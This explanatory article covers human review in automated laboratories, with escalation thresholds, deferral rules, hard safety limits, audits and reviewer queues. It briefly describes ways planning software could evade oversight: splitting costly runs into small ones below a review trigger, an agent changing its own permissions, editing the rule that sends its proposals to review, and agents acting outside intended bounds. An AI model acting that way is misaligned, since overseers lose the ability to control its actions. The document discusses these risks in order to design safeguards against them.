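# Sending only costly, unusual or hazardous experiments to human review in automated laboratories

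## What selective review of experiments means

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results inform the next choice. In most of those in use today, people set a range of conditions and the software searches it for an optimum, such as the temperature and catalyst that give the most product. The machines can work through the night, so they can run more experiments than their scientists can check. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025), a review of the technology and its policy implications, lists a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day. A scientist who spent ten minutes reviewing each one before it ran would need more than fourteen hours a day.

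Selective review is one way to address this mismatch: the laboratory lets cheap, routine experiments go ahead and holds expensive, unfamiliar or hazardous ones for a person to review. A proposal is an experiment that the software has suggested but that has not yet been carried out. It becomes a run once the machines carry it out. Escalation means holding a proposal until a person approves, changes or rejects it. The escalation rule, which can be written or learned, determines which proposals are held.

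### The loop, and where a person can step in

Practitioners describe automated laboratories as working in a loop of four steps (design, make, test and analyse). *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Toronto. The design was a screen of six oxidant systems at four loadings each, plus four controls, to find which mixture turned a starting material into the most dye. The make step was preparing these 28 mixtures on one plate. For the test, an instrument separated each mixture into its components and measured the masses of the molecules. An AI agent then analysed the readings and chose which mixture to measure next, completing the loop.

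The natural place to hold a proposal for review is between design and make, before the lab uses reagents or puts equipment at risk. Where the samples already exist, as in Toronto, that point is just before the measurement. After that, a person can only interrupt. A person can also act earlier by setting limits on a whole campaign, which is a series of runs towards one stated goal within a budget. In the Toronto arrangement, the agent drafts these limits, which cover the objective, the instrument method, the number of injections and the wells it may sample. An expert approves them once and separately switches on execution. The agent then submits measurements without separate approval for each, and the expert can revoke permission or press an emergency stop. Liu and colleagues want to reserve human review for exceptional decisions.

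Holding a proposal for review takes the reviewer's time and can also delay the experiments that would have built on it, because each design depends on earlier results.

### Three proposals and three tiers

A tier is a class of proposals that get the same treatment. A simple scheme has three tiers: run, hold for review, and refuse. For example, the software in a laboratory trying to improve a dye might make three proposals in one afternoon.

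Under selective review, a routine experiment can run without a person checking it first. An example is a repeat of a known assay, such as a two-minute reading of how much light a familiar solution absorbs. The software confirms that the method is on the approved list, that the sample exists and that the budget covers the reading, then adds it to the queue.

Another experiment held for review is a three-month weathering test on the best dye so far. The laboratory already has a one-hour lamp test for fading, but the long exposure has higher fidelity, meaning that it better reflects how the dye lasts in use. Measurement times often differ this much. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that some measurements, such as spectra, take seconds, while others, such as stability in air, take years. The weathering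 test is safe and breaks no limit, but it would occupy a chamber for the full three months. A chemist may approve it, shorten it or decide that the dye does not justify it.

The remaining proposal is a reaction at 230 °C. *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that is not designed for temperatures outside 5 to 200 °C. Suppose the dye laboratory has the same range. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, expresses such bounds as functions of the laboratory's state that must not rise above zero. For the upper bound, the function is c = T − 200, where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 230 °C, c is 30, so the software refuses the reaction. This is a hard limit, which software enforces whatever reasons the proposer gives. Chemists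 who want to run the reaction have to change the limit or the equipment, which is a decision about the laboratory rather than about a single run.

A reaction at 195 °C would pass the same test by five degrees. *Safe-SDL* recommends automatically escalating operations as they approach the edge of the permitted domain, so a careful laboratory might also hold this reaction for human review, although it is neither expensive nor forbidden.

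### Cost, novelty and hazard

A trigger is the property of an experiment that sets off the escalation rule. Cost covers the money, material and instrument time that a run consumes. Novelty is how far an experiment departs from what the laboratory has done before, which limits the guidance available from its records and its software's predictions. Hazard is the potential to injure people, damage equipment or release something harmful. These properties are better kept separate than combined into a single score of "riskiness" because they vary independently, as a few invented proposals show.

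| Proposal | Cost | Novelty | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat light-absorption reading of a known dye | Low | Low | Low |
| Three-month weathering test of the same dye | High | Low | Low |
| Bleach added to an acidic mixture, which releases chlorine gas | Low | Low | High |
| Untried blend of food colourings | Low | High | Low |

A rule based only on price would not send the bleach to human review. Price is an even worse guide to hazard in biology. Tobias and Wahab point out that self-driving laboratories typically handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most chemical accidents. Organisms replicate, so starting with a small quantity doesn't give the same assurance for an inexpensive biological run.

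The same separation appears in the mathematics of choosing experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule under which the software picks the experiment with the highest value of

expected usefulness + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

where η, λ and κ are weights that somebody has to set. Cost and risk have separate weights, so a laboratory can be relaxed about money and strict about danger. Two consequences follow for selective review. The information term is largest where the outcome is most uncertain, and that is often unfamiliar territory, so a novelty trigger will tend to hold the proposals that the planning software ranks highest. And because the terms add up, a large enough gain in information can outweigh the risk penalty. A penalty therefore cannot do the work of a hard limit.

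The triggers are harder to score than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the cost of a run differs from the cost of a failure. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) rejects full autonomy for national facilities that many research groups share, partly because a failure at an experimental station there is so expensive, but treats it as a reasonable aspiration for a group that owns its equipment. Second, a hazard can arise from a combination of steps. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that software may assemble individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence, which a rule that scores one step at a time would miss.

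### Checks by software and decisions by people

"Approval" can mean two different things, and the first is automatic checking. In the Toronto system, software checks every request to see whether the emergency stop is on, the request fits the campaign limits, the sample exists and the instrument is free. If a request fails, the system returns an error message. *Safe-SDL* would add a simulation of the whole operation, because a process can start and finish within its limits but breach them in between. These checks compare a request with conditions that somebody wrote down, so they are only as reliable as the conditions and the simulation.

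A human reviewer can consider facts that nobody wrote down, for instance that the weathering chamber has been unreliable since last week, or that a competitor has just published the same dye. But human review is slow, and a laboratory can do only a limited amount of it.

Software can sort proposals and hold some for people to judge. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such an arrangement in scientific computing, where mistakes can waste processor time or damage files. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it needs the user's confirmation to write elsewhere in the home directory or submit a workflow. The developers restricted writes outside the project folders after noticing that an agent might otherwise change its own permissions. An automated laboratory has the same weakness if the software that proposes experiments can edit the rule that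 sends them to human review.

Checks and sign-off at the bench do not replace older laboratory safety measures. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) states that institutional approval and on-site training remain necessary alongside its software gate. Telling a language model to be careful does not count as a check. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) calls such loose instructions an inadequate safety layer, citing agents that have acted outside their intended bounds. It asks for explicit limits on authority and human checkpoints wherever AI systems run physical experiments.

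### Approve everything, or only what is risky?

Tobias and Wahab take the strict position. They want people who understand each autonomous experiment to be accountable for it, and they think this requires those people to "review and approve all experimental plans and executable code". The reviewers should consider the properties of the chemicals, the biological sequences and strains, how materials are handled and disposed of, and how a spill would be contained.

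One of their reasons is that they do not think AI is reliable enough to be in charge of safety, and they doubt that the public would accept it. Another is that no legal system holds a machine liable for damages. If no person is responsible for an experiment, someone it injures may be told that the AI failed and find nobody to sue. They also fear that one conspicuous accident could lead to the whole field being obstructed. Remote "cloud" laboratories, which run experiments for distant customers, add to this worry because a knowledgeable person is less likely to be watching and able to step in.

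They add that nothing should be able to change a plan after a person approves it. This is difficult in practice. On the MIT platform, for example, software agents add or change steps when something goes wrong, and its designers concede that the final workflow may differ substantially from the original proposal. Under this rule, a laboratory would have to forbid such repairs or have a person approve each one.

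How much work the strict position requires depends on what counts as a plan, because in a closed loop the later experiments have not been chosen when the campaign begins. If the plan is the whole campaign, with its goal, bounds and code, one approval can cover hundreds of runs, and the Toronto arrangement comes close to complying. If each proposed experiment is a separate plan, the mobile robot would have needed 86 approvals a day. Tobias and Wahab do not settle which reading is correct. Their ban on later changes fits the second better, since an adaptive campaign revises its list of experiments after every result, and this is the reading that conflicts with selective review.

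King, who built two of the earliest robot scientists, argues that governance should be proportionate to risk. He says institutions should weigh the severity and likelihood of harm, whether it is reversible, and what physical equipment the system can reach. Hazardous or irreversible actions would need explicit human authorisation, with safety interlocks that the planning software cannot override. He objects to blanket sign-off because a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability. A real reviewer needs information, authority, competence and time, and at 86 proposals a day the reviewer would run short of time first. *Safe-SDL* argues that operators who face too much data become less vigilant, so their screens should show anomalies and hide routine status information.

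Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, observe that automated methods often produce hypotheses and claims faster than anyone can examine them independently, and they build human approval steps into their own research system. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* reports that AI-generated manuscripts are arriving faster than peer review can handle them. These backlogs of text make it plausible that reviewers of physical experiments would also fall behind, but they do not measure it.

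The argument would not apply if people carried out the experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) outlines a system in which an AI proposes informative experiments, a software guardrail screens out dangerous ones, and people perform or simulate the rest. Laboratories automate to work faster, and this arrangement would give up much of that speed.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Both keep humans responsible, want a way to halt the system, and would have a person review dangerous runs. King also proposes a way to handle liability. Before deployment, an institution would write down who may authorise each class of experiment, who monitors it and who can suspend it, so that a named person answers for routine runs without having read each one. This partly addresses the legal worry but does little to reduce the distrust, because software would still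 decide which class a proposal belongs to.

Whether that distrust is justified depends partly on how many missed cases and false alarms the rule produces. A missed case is a proposal that the rule should have escalated but did not. Requiring human approval for every proposal eliminates missed cases, but it does not eliminate accidents, since a tired reviewer can approve a bad plan. A false alarm is an escalated proposal that needed no review. False alarms use up review capacity, the number of proposals that reviewers can examine in a day. If the escalation rate (the share of proposals held for review) climbs high enough, a selective scheme in effect becomes universal approval.

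Recovered throughput is the share of the gap in runs per day between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing that selective review closes. If a laboratory manages 20 runs a day with universal approval, 80 with none and 65 with selective review, it has recovered 45 of the 60 runs lost to universal approval, or 75%. That figure means little without the number of missed cases, which needs to be counted separately for each trigger because a missed weathering test ties up a chamber for three months, while a missed chlorine release can put someone in hospital.

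## Setting the threshold for review and estimating its errors

Reviewing a proposal is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the review. Let p be the chance that the proposed run is bad, meaning that a well-informed reviewer would change or reject it. Let L be the loss if a bad run goes ahead, s the share of bad runs that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of reviewing one proposal, including the delay.

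### The expected-cost rule

If the laboratory runs a proposal without review, its expected loss is p × L. If it escalates the proposal, it pays c for certain, and it still loses L when the run is bad and the reviewer fails to notice, which happens with probability p × (1 − s). Escalation is therefore cheaper when

c + p(1 − s)L < pL, which simplifies to psL > c.

Dividing both sides by sL gives the threshold: escalate when p is greater than c/(sL).

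Suppose a review costs $60, with $30 for a chemist's time and $30 for idle equipment, and reviewers catch 90% of bad runs. If a bad run would lose $5,000, the threshold is 60/(0.9 × 5,000), or a 1.3% chance of failure. The laboratory should therefore hold a proposal for review even if it has a 98% chance of going well. If a bad run would lose only $50, review is never worthwhile, because even when a run is certain to fail, a $60 review would save only $45 on average. With these figures, any loss below $67 is too small to justify a review.

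The cost and hazard triggers mostly concern L, while novelty mostly concerns p. An untried blend of food colourings may well fail, but the failure would waste only a few cents of dye, so novelty alone is no reason to hold it. The three-month weathering test has a small p and a large L. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* rejects full autonomy at shared facilities because failures there are expensive. This also means a large L, which lowers the threshold at those facilities.

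The formula omits the cost of wrongly rejecting good proposals. If reviewers reject 2% of good proposals, each worth $500 to the laboratory, every review costs about $10 more on average, and the threshold for the $5,000 loss rises from 1.3% to 1.6%.

A reviewer who rewrites experiments can do more damage than one who only vetoes them. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a threshold for a weaker AI model that can hand its task to a stronger one. At the end of its work, the weaker model should hand over the task if its chance of success is below q − c/L, where q is the stronger model's reliability. With q at 90% and the same dollar figures, it should do so when its chance of failure exceeds 11.2%, whereas the laboratory's threshold is 1.3%. The thresholds differ because the stronger model redoes the whole task and may fail where the weaker one would have succeeded. A laboratory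 whose reviewers often redesign proposals should therefore set its threshold higher than the simple formula suggests.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, simulated reviewers who could replace a program's answer. The program used weather and river flow to judge whether the Columbia River was warm enough to harm salmon. Without review, it was right on 92.7% of days. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Review improved accuracy only if the reviewer was more accurate than the program on the cases sent for review.

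### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Chow (1957) applied this reasoning to machines that read printed characters, assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looking for the system with the lowest expected cost. In what is now called Chow's rule, an error costs 1 and declining to answer costs c, so the machine should decline when the probability of its best answer is at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2, where the machine should answer only if one of them is more than 80% likely. If costs are measured in units of L and the reviewer is perfect, Chow's rule gives the laboratory's threshold, c/L.

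In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the rule's cost of declining varies from case to case. A laboratory needs this because a pipetting plan takes less time to check than an unfamiliar synthesis. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a probability falls on. A laboratory with a 1.3% threshold does not need to find out whether a doubtful proposal has a 5% or a 40% chance of being bad, unless it has too few reviewers and must rank the proposals.

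Chow's rule includes a penalty for declining a case but does not account for how well the human will do. Madras and colleagues criticised this in 2018 and proposed learning to defer, in which software learns whether to send each case to a person or a machine, taking the person's errors into account. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so developers train such systems by minimising a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, devised a substitute that is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best deferral decisions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) presents a method that includes a known fee for each expert and sends each case to the one with the lowest expected total cost. A laboratory could use the same approach to choose between a duty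 chemist and a more expensive biosafety officer.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a method that needs only one expert's opinion per training case. Earlier methods for teams of experts needed every expert's opinion on every case, which few organisations have. The new method also allows for errors of unequal cost and for limits on each expert's workload. In tests on fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. Alves and colleagues advise against training the predictor and the deferral rule together, because the predictor then becomes worse at the cases likely to be deferred. This would be a problem for a laboratory that runs through nights and weekends, because the predictor has to handle those cases itself when reviewers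 are away.

### Estimating the chance of a bad run

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they usually are not known in real problems, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The 2000 paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. A laboratory could similarly set one threshold for heating steps and another for liquid handling, and adjust each using the record for that type of step.

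Small errors in p matter most when the threshold is low. In the main test by Yu and colleagues, missing a dangerously warm day counted as 100 times as bad as a review, so the threshold for a day the program considered safe was 1%. They trained a second model on six groups of warning signals to estimate the chance that the program was wrong. This model ranked the program's errors slightly better than the program's own confidence did, but using it led to a higher loss, equivalent to 0.567 reviews per day compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. It also sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The model had learned from 1,195 records, of which about 98 were errors, and Yu and colleagues say they would need a longer record to resolve risks near 1%. A laboratory with records of only a few dozen bad runs is likely to have the same difficulty.

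Asking a language model how confident it is does not solve the problem. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and films, and asked them whether to act on each answer or escalate it. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their willingness to escalate also varied widely. One model escalated half its decisions when told its information was about 53% accurate, while two would have escalated more than half even at 100%. Size did not predict how readily a model escalated.

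DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained one of the smaller models to compare the expected cost of an error with the cost of escalating. It made almost perfect decisions when the prompt stated the probability of being right. When they removed that figure, the model used an invented one, which lowered its score to about 84%. The tests covered office decisions and did not include the strongest current models, so they cannot show how well a model would judge a chemical synthesis. But they suggest that a laboratory should measure the accuracy of its own model's probability estimates before relying on them.

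Shaikh reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically. The extra cost of a deferral system depends on how well calibrated its probabilities are, and improving those probabilities matters more than refining the decision rule. When probabilities are well calibrated, about 2% of the proposals given a 2% risk, for example, turn out to be bad.

Even a well-calibrated model may give a meaningless probability for an unfamiliar proposal. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty rejection, where a case is unlike anything in the training data, from ambiguity rejection, where it falls between known categories. Yu and colleagues handled novel cases by assuming at least a 50% risk of error whenever the readings were far from the training data. When they moved the program to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days,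 this safeguard flagged every day at every station. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, assuming perfect reviewers with unlimited time. In a laboratory starting on a new kind of chemistry, a sensible novelty trigger may likewise send nearly every proposal to review until the model has local records to learn from.

### Ranking proposals when review capacity is fixed

The threshold is appropriate only if reviewers can examine every proposal that exceeds it. If 13 proposals exceed the threshold and reviewers can examine only ten, the laboratory should choose the ten with the largest expected saving, psL − c. Yu and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the total cost and that each additional review saves no more than the one before it.

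Ranking proposals by probability of loss alone can give a different order from ranking them by the expected savings from review. Suppose one proposal has a 20% chance of losing $500 and another has a 3% chance of losing $20,000. If a review costs $60 and prevents 90% of the expected loss, reviewing the first proposal saves an expected $30 after paying for the review, while reviewing the second saves $480.

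Proposals arrive throughout the day, so the laboratory rarely has a complete list to rank. It can approximate a ranking by adding to c the saving it loses when one review displaces another. If that saving is typically $100, the effective cost of a review rises from $60 to $160, and the threshold for a $5,000 loss rises from 1.3% to 3.6%. Proposals between the two thresholds would benefit from review but won't get it that day. The laboratory has to decide in advance whether these proposals wait or run, and waiting is the safer default for anything hazardous.

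Reviews also take different amounts of time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, score each item by multiplying its risk, its impact and how readily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of the review. Reviewing the highest-scoring items first gives a good approximation of the best set. Finding the exact best set is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable combination of items that fits within a limit.

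Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk or by the team's score. The available evidence could correct about 43 of the errors selected by risk and about 102 of those selected by the score. However, the score left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because it favoured wrong numbers that a reviewer could easily look up.

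A laboratory using psL could make the same trade without noticing. If reviewers recognise only one in ten unstable mixtures, s is 0.1 and those proposals move down the review list, however dangerous they are. The lower ranking is correct in that human review is a poor defence against unstable mixtures, but the laboratory still needs some other defence.

### Hard limits beside the formula

For severe losses, the threshold can be too low to use. If a bad run would cost $5 million, a $60 review pays whenever p exceeds 0.0013%, or one in 75,000. A laboratory that receives 200 proposals a day would need more than a year to receive 75,000, and at that rate it would expect only one failure among them. It could not estimate p from its own records precisely enough to distinguish proposals just above the threshold from those just below. It would also have to put a dollar value on injuries.

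Hard limits, such as the dye laboratory's 200 °C cap, need no estimate of p. *Safe-SDL* combines many of them into a constraint set, the laboratory states in which every limit holds. A state includes temperature, pressures, equipment positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure, so limits can also keep incompatible chemicals apart or the robot arm out of a certain space. A proposal that exceeds the temperature limit is outside the set even if it is far below the pressure limit.

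*Safe-SDL* also defines a smaller region from which the control system can always keep the laboratory within bounds. When the planning software sends a command that would take the laboratory out of this region, a controller substitutes the closest command that keeps it inside.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates this protection with a plan to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would rise to 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan and suggests adding the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the reaction proceeds. No one has to review the plan, so a good limit can reduce the review workload as well as the danger.

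Limits depend on the software having accurate information about the laboratory. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an automated system mistook a ring-shaped byproduct for its target because the two had the same mass, and continued to the next steps. A rule about incompatible chemicals would have checked the wrong substance.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines a probability threshold with fixed conditions. An agent should escalate if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its spending limit. A laboratory can add a refusal step before this rule, so that the software first refuses proposals that break a hard limit, then holds those that are irreversible or over the spending limit, and applies the expected-cost formula to the rest.

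### Splitting one large request into small ones

A cost limit on each run does not limit total spending. If the laboratory holds for review every run that costs more than $1,000, the software can still spend $6,000 on 12 runs of $500 without triggering a review. Software that learns to finish campaigns quickly may come to favour small runs, even if evading review is not its goal, because only large runs wait for approval.

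The expected-cost rule has the same weakness when the laboratory applies it run by run. Suppose a $5,000 batch has a 3% chance of being bad. A $60 review would prevent an expected loss of $135, so the laboratory holds the batch. If the laboratory instead divides the batch into 100 runs that each risk $50 with the same 3% chance, reviewing any one run would prevent an expected loss of only $1.35, so all 100 go ahead. The total expected loss is still $150, and one review of the whole series would have been worthwhile.

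Splitting can be good practice if the software stops after the first few failures. It offers less protection when failures appear only at the end, or when every run shares a fault such as a mislabelled bottle.

A cumulative limit counts earlier experiments as well as the proposed one. For example, the laboratory could hold a proposal for review if its cost, added to everything spent since the last approval, exceeds $1,000. The first 20 runs at $50 would then go ahead, and a reviewer would see the 21st along with the results so far. *Safe-SDL* includes material stocks in the state it checks, and it proposes enforcing fire-code limits on chemical inventory as hard limits. An inventory limit works however the software divides its orders, because it applies to the amount of solvent in the room.

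The choice of what to count matters as much as the limit itself. The Toronto campaign run by Liu and colleagues had an initial limit of 20 injections into its measuring instrument. The count excluded 11 injections made before the researcher approved the campaign and one blank used to develop the method. About 20 minutes after approval, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record and bypassed the approval process. The campaign used exactly 20 counted injections, and the instrument performed 32 in all.

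Nothing went wrong as a result, and a person made the change, but the same gaps would weaken a limit on something hazardous. The laboratory should count by material and location as well as by campaign, so that opening a second campaign does not provide a new allowance. It should also use a rolling period, because if a weekly allowance resets on Monday, software can use up one allowance on Sunday and another the next morning.

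### Error rates in an example laboratory

Suppose a laboratory's software makes 200 proposals a day, of which 2% are bad, and its escalation rule flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. These invented figures show how the quantities interact. Measured error rates for hazard checks vary considerably.

| Proposals per day | Escalated | Run without review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
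| Good | 9.8 | 186.2 | 196 |
| Total | 13.4 | 186.6 | 200 |

The laboratory escalates 13.4 proposals a day, or 6.7% of the total. Only 27% of these are bad. The rest are false alarms, because good proposals are so much more common than bad ones, even though the rule flags just one good proposal in 20. If the share of bad proposals fell to 0.2%, the same rule would still escalate about ten a day, and fewer than 4% of those would be bad. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may start approving proposals without reading them closely.

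The rule misses 0.4 bad proposals a day, or one every 2.5 days. If reviewers catch 90% of the bad proposals they see, they approve another 0.36 a day. The laboratory therefore carries out about 0.76 bad runs a day, and improving the escalation rule alone could prevent only about half of them.

These rates also determine when selective review is the cheapest policy. If each review costs $60 and each bad run loses $5,000, the laboratory would lose $20,000 a day with no review. Reviewing everything would cost $14,000 a day, including losses from bad runs that reviewers approve, and selective review would cost about $4,600. Selective review remains cheapest for losses between about $250 and $31,000 per bad run. Above that range, reviewing everything is cheaper, if reviewers stay equally alert with 200 proposals to read.

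A stricter rule would miss fewer bad proposals but send more good ones to review. Suppose the laboratory changed its rule to flag 95% of bad proposals, and the share of good ones it flagged rose to 15%. Escalations would increase from 13.4 to 33.2 a day, and the additional 19.8 reviews would include 0.2 bad proposals, or one in 99. At $60 per review, the change is worthwhile only if a bad run costs more than about $6,600.

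### Finding the missed cases

The laboratory in this example would not know most of these figures. It would record 13.4 reviews a day and about 3.2 rejections, the bad proposals that reviewers caught, but not the 0.4 that the rule missed, because nobody examined them. Anyone who calculated the rule's accuracy from reviewed cases would find that it had flagged every known bad proposal. This is verification bias, which arises when only the cases that a test flags receive a more thorough check.

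Some misses are easy to notice, as when a chlorine release sets off an alarm or a broken pump stops the next run. Others can go unnoticed because they produce a plausible but wrong measurement, or waste a weathering chamber for three months without anyone asking whether the test was sensible. A rule that learns from reviewers' decisions can't learn from these misses, since it never receives a correction for a proposal that it let through.

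The performance measures in *Safe-SDL* include the rate of safety incidents and the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags, but not the share of unsafe operations that it lets through. A laboratory could therefore improve its false alarm figure by flagging fewer operations. The incident rate would eventually rise if the additional misses caused visible accidents, but misses that caused no visible accident might not affect it at all.

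The remedy is to review a random sample of the proposals that the rule did not flag. In the example laboratory, auditing 5% of them would add about 9.3 reviews a day and find 0.02 missed bad proposals a day, or one every 50 days, assuming that the auditors recognise every bad proposal they see. At $60 a review, each discovery would cost about $28,000. That is a poor return if the only aim is to stop bad runs, but the audit also provides the only unbiased estimate of how many bad proposals the rule misses.

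The laboratory would learn little from 50 days without a discovery. Even if audits find one miss every 50 days on average, there is a 37% chance of finding none in that time. The laboratory could learn faster by concentrating audits where it expects misses. If half of them were among the 10% of unflagged proposals closest to the threshold, auditing only that group would find one every ten days on average for the same effort. But the laboratory would then learn nothing about the other 90%, so some audits should still sample from all unflagged proposals. When sampling rates differ, the calculation has to give more weight to findings from the groups that auditors sample less often.

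Auditors should not know which proposals the rule flagged. If they expect the randomly selected proposals to be safe, they may read them less carefully and miss the errors the audit is meant to find.

### How many clean runs justify more autonomy

Suppose the laboratory checks n runs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when r is approximately 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 300 checked runs with no failures, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

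*Safe-SDL* proposes to increase autonomy in steps. At its second level, software carries out experiments while people monitor it continuously. At the third, it works alone within defined limits, with a person on standby. A system moves up after enough operations without an incident to support its safety claims statistically, which is "typically hundreds of successful operations". It moves down automatically after an incident and can move up again only once people have found the cause and verified the correction.

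The laboratory should stop reviewing a class of runs only when the upper bound on their failure rate is below the rate at which review is worth its cost. If a review costs $60 and catches 90% of bad runs, the number of clean runs needed to meet this condition rises in proportion to the loss from a bad run, so hundreds may not be enough when the loss is large.

| Loss from a bad run | Review pays above | Clean runs needed | Time at 200 runs a day |
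|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.3% | 225 | About 1 day |
| $50,000 | 0.13% | 2,250 | 11 days |
| $500,000 | 0.013% | 22,500 | 16 weeks |
| $5 million | 0.0013% | 225,000 | 3 years |

*Safe-SDL*'s figure is therefore reasonable for runs that could waste a few thousand dollars, but far too small for runs that could destroy an expensive instrument or seriously injure someone. In a laboratory that does 200 runs a day, a 1% failure rate would allow two failures a day. For severe hazards, the laboratory would have to rely on hard limits and physical safeguards instead of a record without failures.

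The table also assumes that somebody checked every run. A lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence because people can miss failures. If they notice only one in ten, 300 runs without a reported incident are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. In the example laboratory, a 5% audit covers 9.3 unflagged runs a day, so checking 300 runs would take about a month.

The runs must also resemble those that the software will carry out with less human oversight. Three hundred repeats of one reaction are weak evidence of how often a different one will fail, and a record from continuous monitoring may include runs that would have failed if an operator had not intervened. A major change to the planning software can also alter the failure rate, and the old record then no longer applies.

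Restarting the count after each failure also rewards lucky streaks. A system that fails in 1% of runs will eventually have 300 successes in a row, on average after about 1,940 runs, or less than ten days at 200 a day. *Safe-SDL*'s requirement to correct the cause of each incident helps only if the correction works. A laboratory can avoid rewarding luck by choosing the number of runs in advance and counting every failure. If it allows one failure, it needs about 475 runs instead of 300 to support the same 1% bound.

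## Calculating how much throughput selective review recovers

The error rates of an escalation rule determine how many proposals go to reviewers. The number of runs the laboratory loses to review depends mainly on whether its experiments can go ahead without one another's results.

### Independent runs

When a laboratory screens a list of catalysts drawn up in advance, no run depends on any other. Let C be the number of runs the machines can do in a day, R the review capacity in proposals per day, and f the escalation rate, or the share of proposals flagged for review. Review limits the laboratory to R/f proposals a day, so its throughput is the smaller of C and R/f.

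The example laboratory has C = 200 and f = 6.7%, and most of the flagged proposals are false alarms. Suppose one reviewer spends ten minutes on each proposal for eight hours a day, so that R = 48. Reviewing everything limits the laboratory to 48 runs a day. Under selective review, the limit R/f is about 716 runs a day, far more than the machines can do, so the laboratory carries out all 200 and recovers the whole gap. The reviewer is busy for about two and a quarter hours.

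Review limits throughput only when f exceeds R/C, which is 24% here.

| Escalation rate | Reviews needed for 200 runs | Runs per day | Recovered throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 13.4 | 200 | 100% |
| 24% | 48 | 200 | 100% |
| 30% | 60 | 160 | 74% |
| 50% | 100 | 96 | 32% |
| 100% | 200 | 48 | 0% |

As long as less than 24% of proposals go to review, a more cautious rule takes more of the reviewer's time without reducing the number of runs. The stricter rule considered earlier would escalate 33.2 proposals a day, and a 5% audit of the unflagged proposals would add another 8.3. The total, 41.5, is within the reviewer's capacity of 48 a day.

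The formula assumes that the laboratory runs flagged and unflagged experiments in the same proportions as the software proposes them. The laboratory could instead let flagged experiments pile up. At a 50% escalation rate and 200 proposals a day, it would run the 100 unflagged proposals and the 48 flagged ones that the reviewer had time to check. This would raise recovered throughput from 32% to 66%, but the backlog would grow by 52 proposals a day and the campaign would shift towards cheap and familiar experiments.

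### Waiting for a reviewer on duty

A reviewer with enough capacity on average can still have a queue, because flagged proposals arrive irregularly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, to people who check the output of AI systems. For one reviewer and randomly timed arrivals,

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

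where m is the average time a review takes and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews fill. The term v measures how much review times vary. It is the variance divided by the square of the mean, so it is 0 if every review takes exactly ten minutes and 1 if many are short and a few are very long.

The table assumes v = 1 and, for now, that all flagged proposals arrive during the reviewer's eight-hour shift.

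| Escalations per day | Reviewer's time filled | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 13.4 (original rule) | 28% | 4 minutes |
| 33.2 (stricter rule) | 69% | 22 minutes |
| 41.5 (stricter rule and audit) | 86% | 64 minutes |
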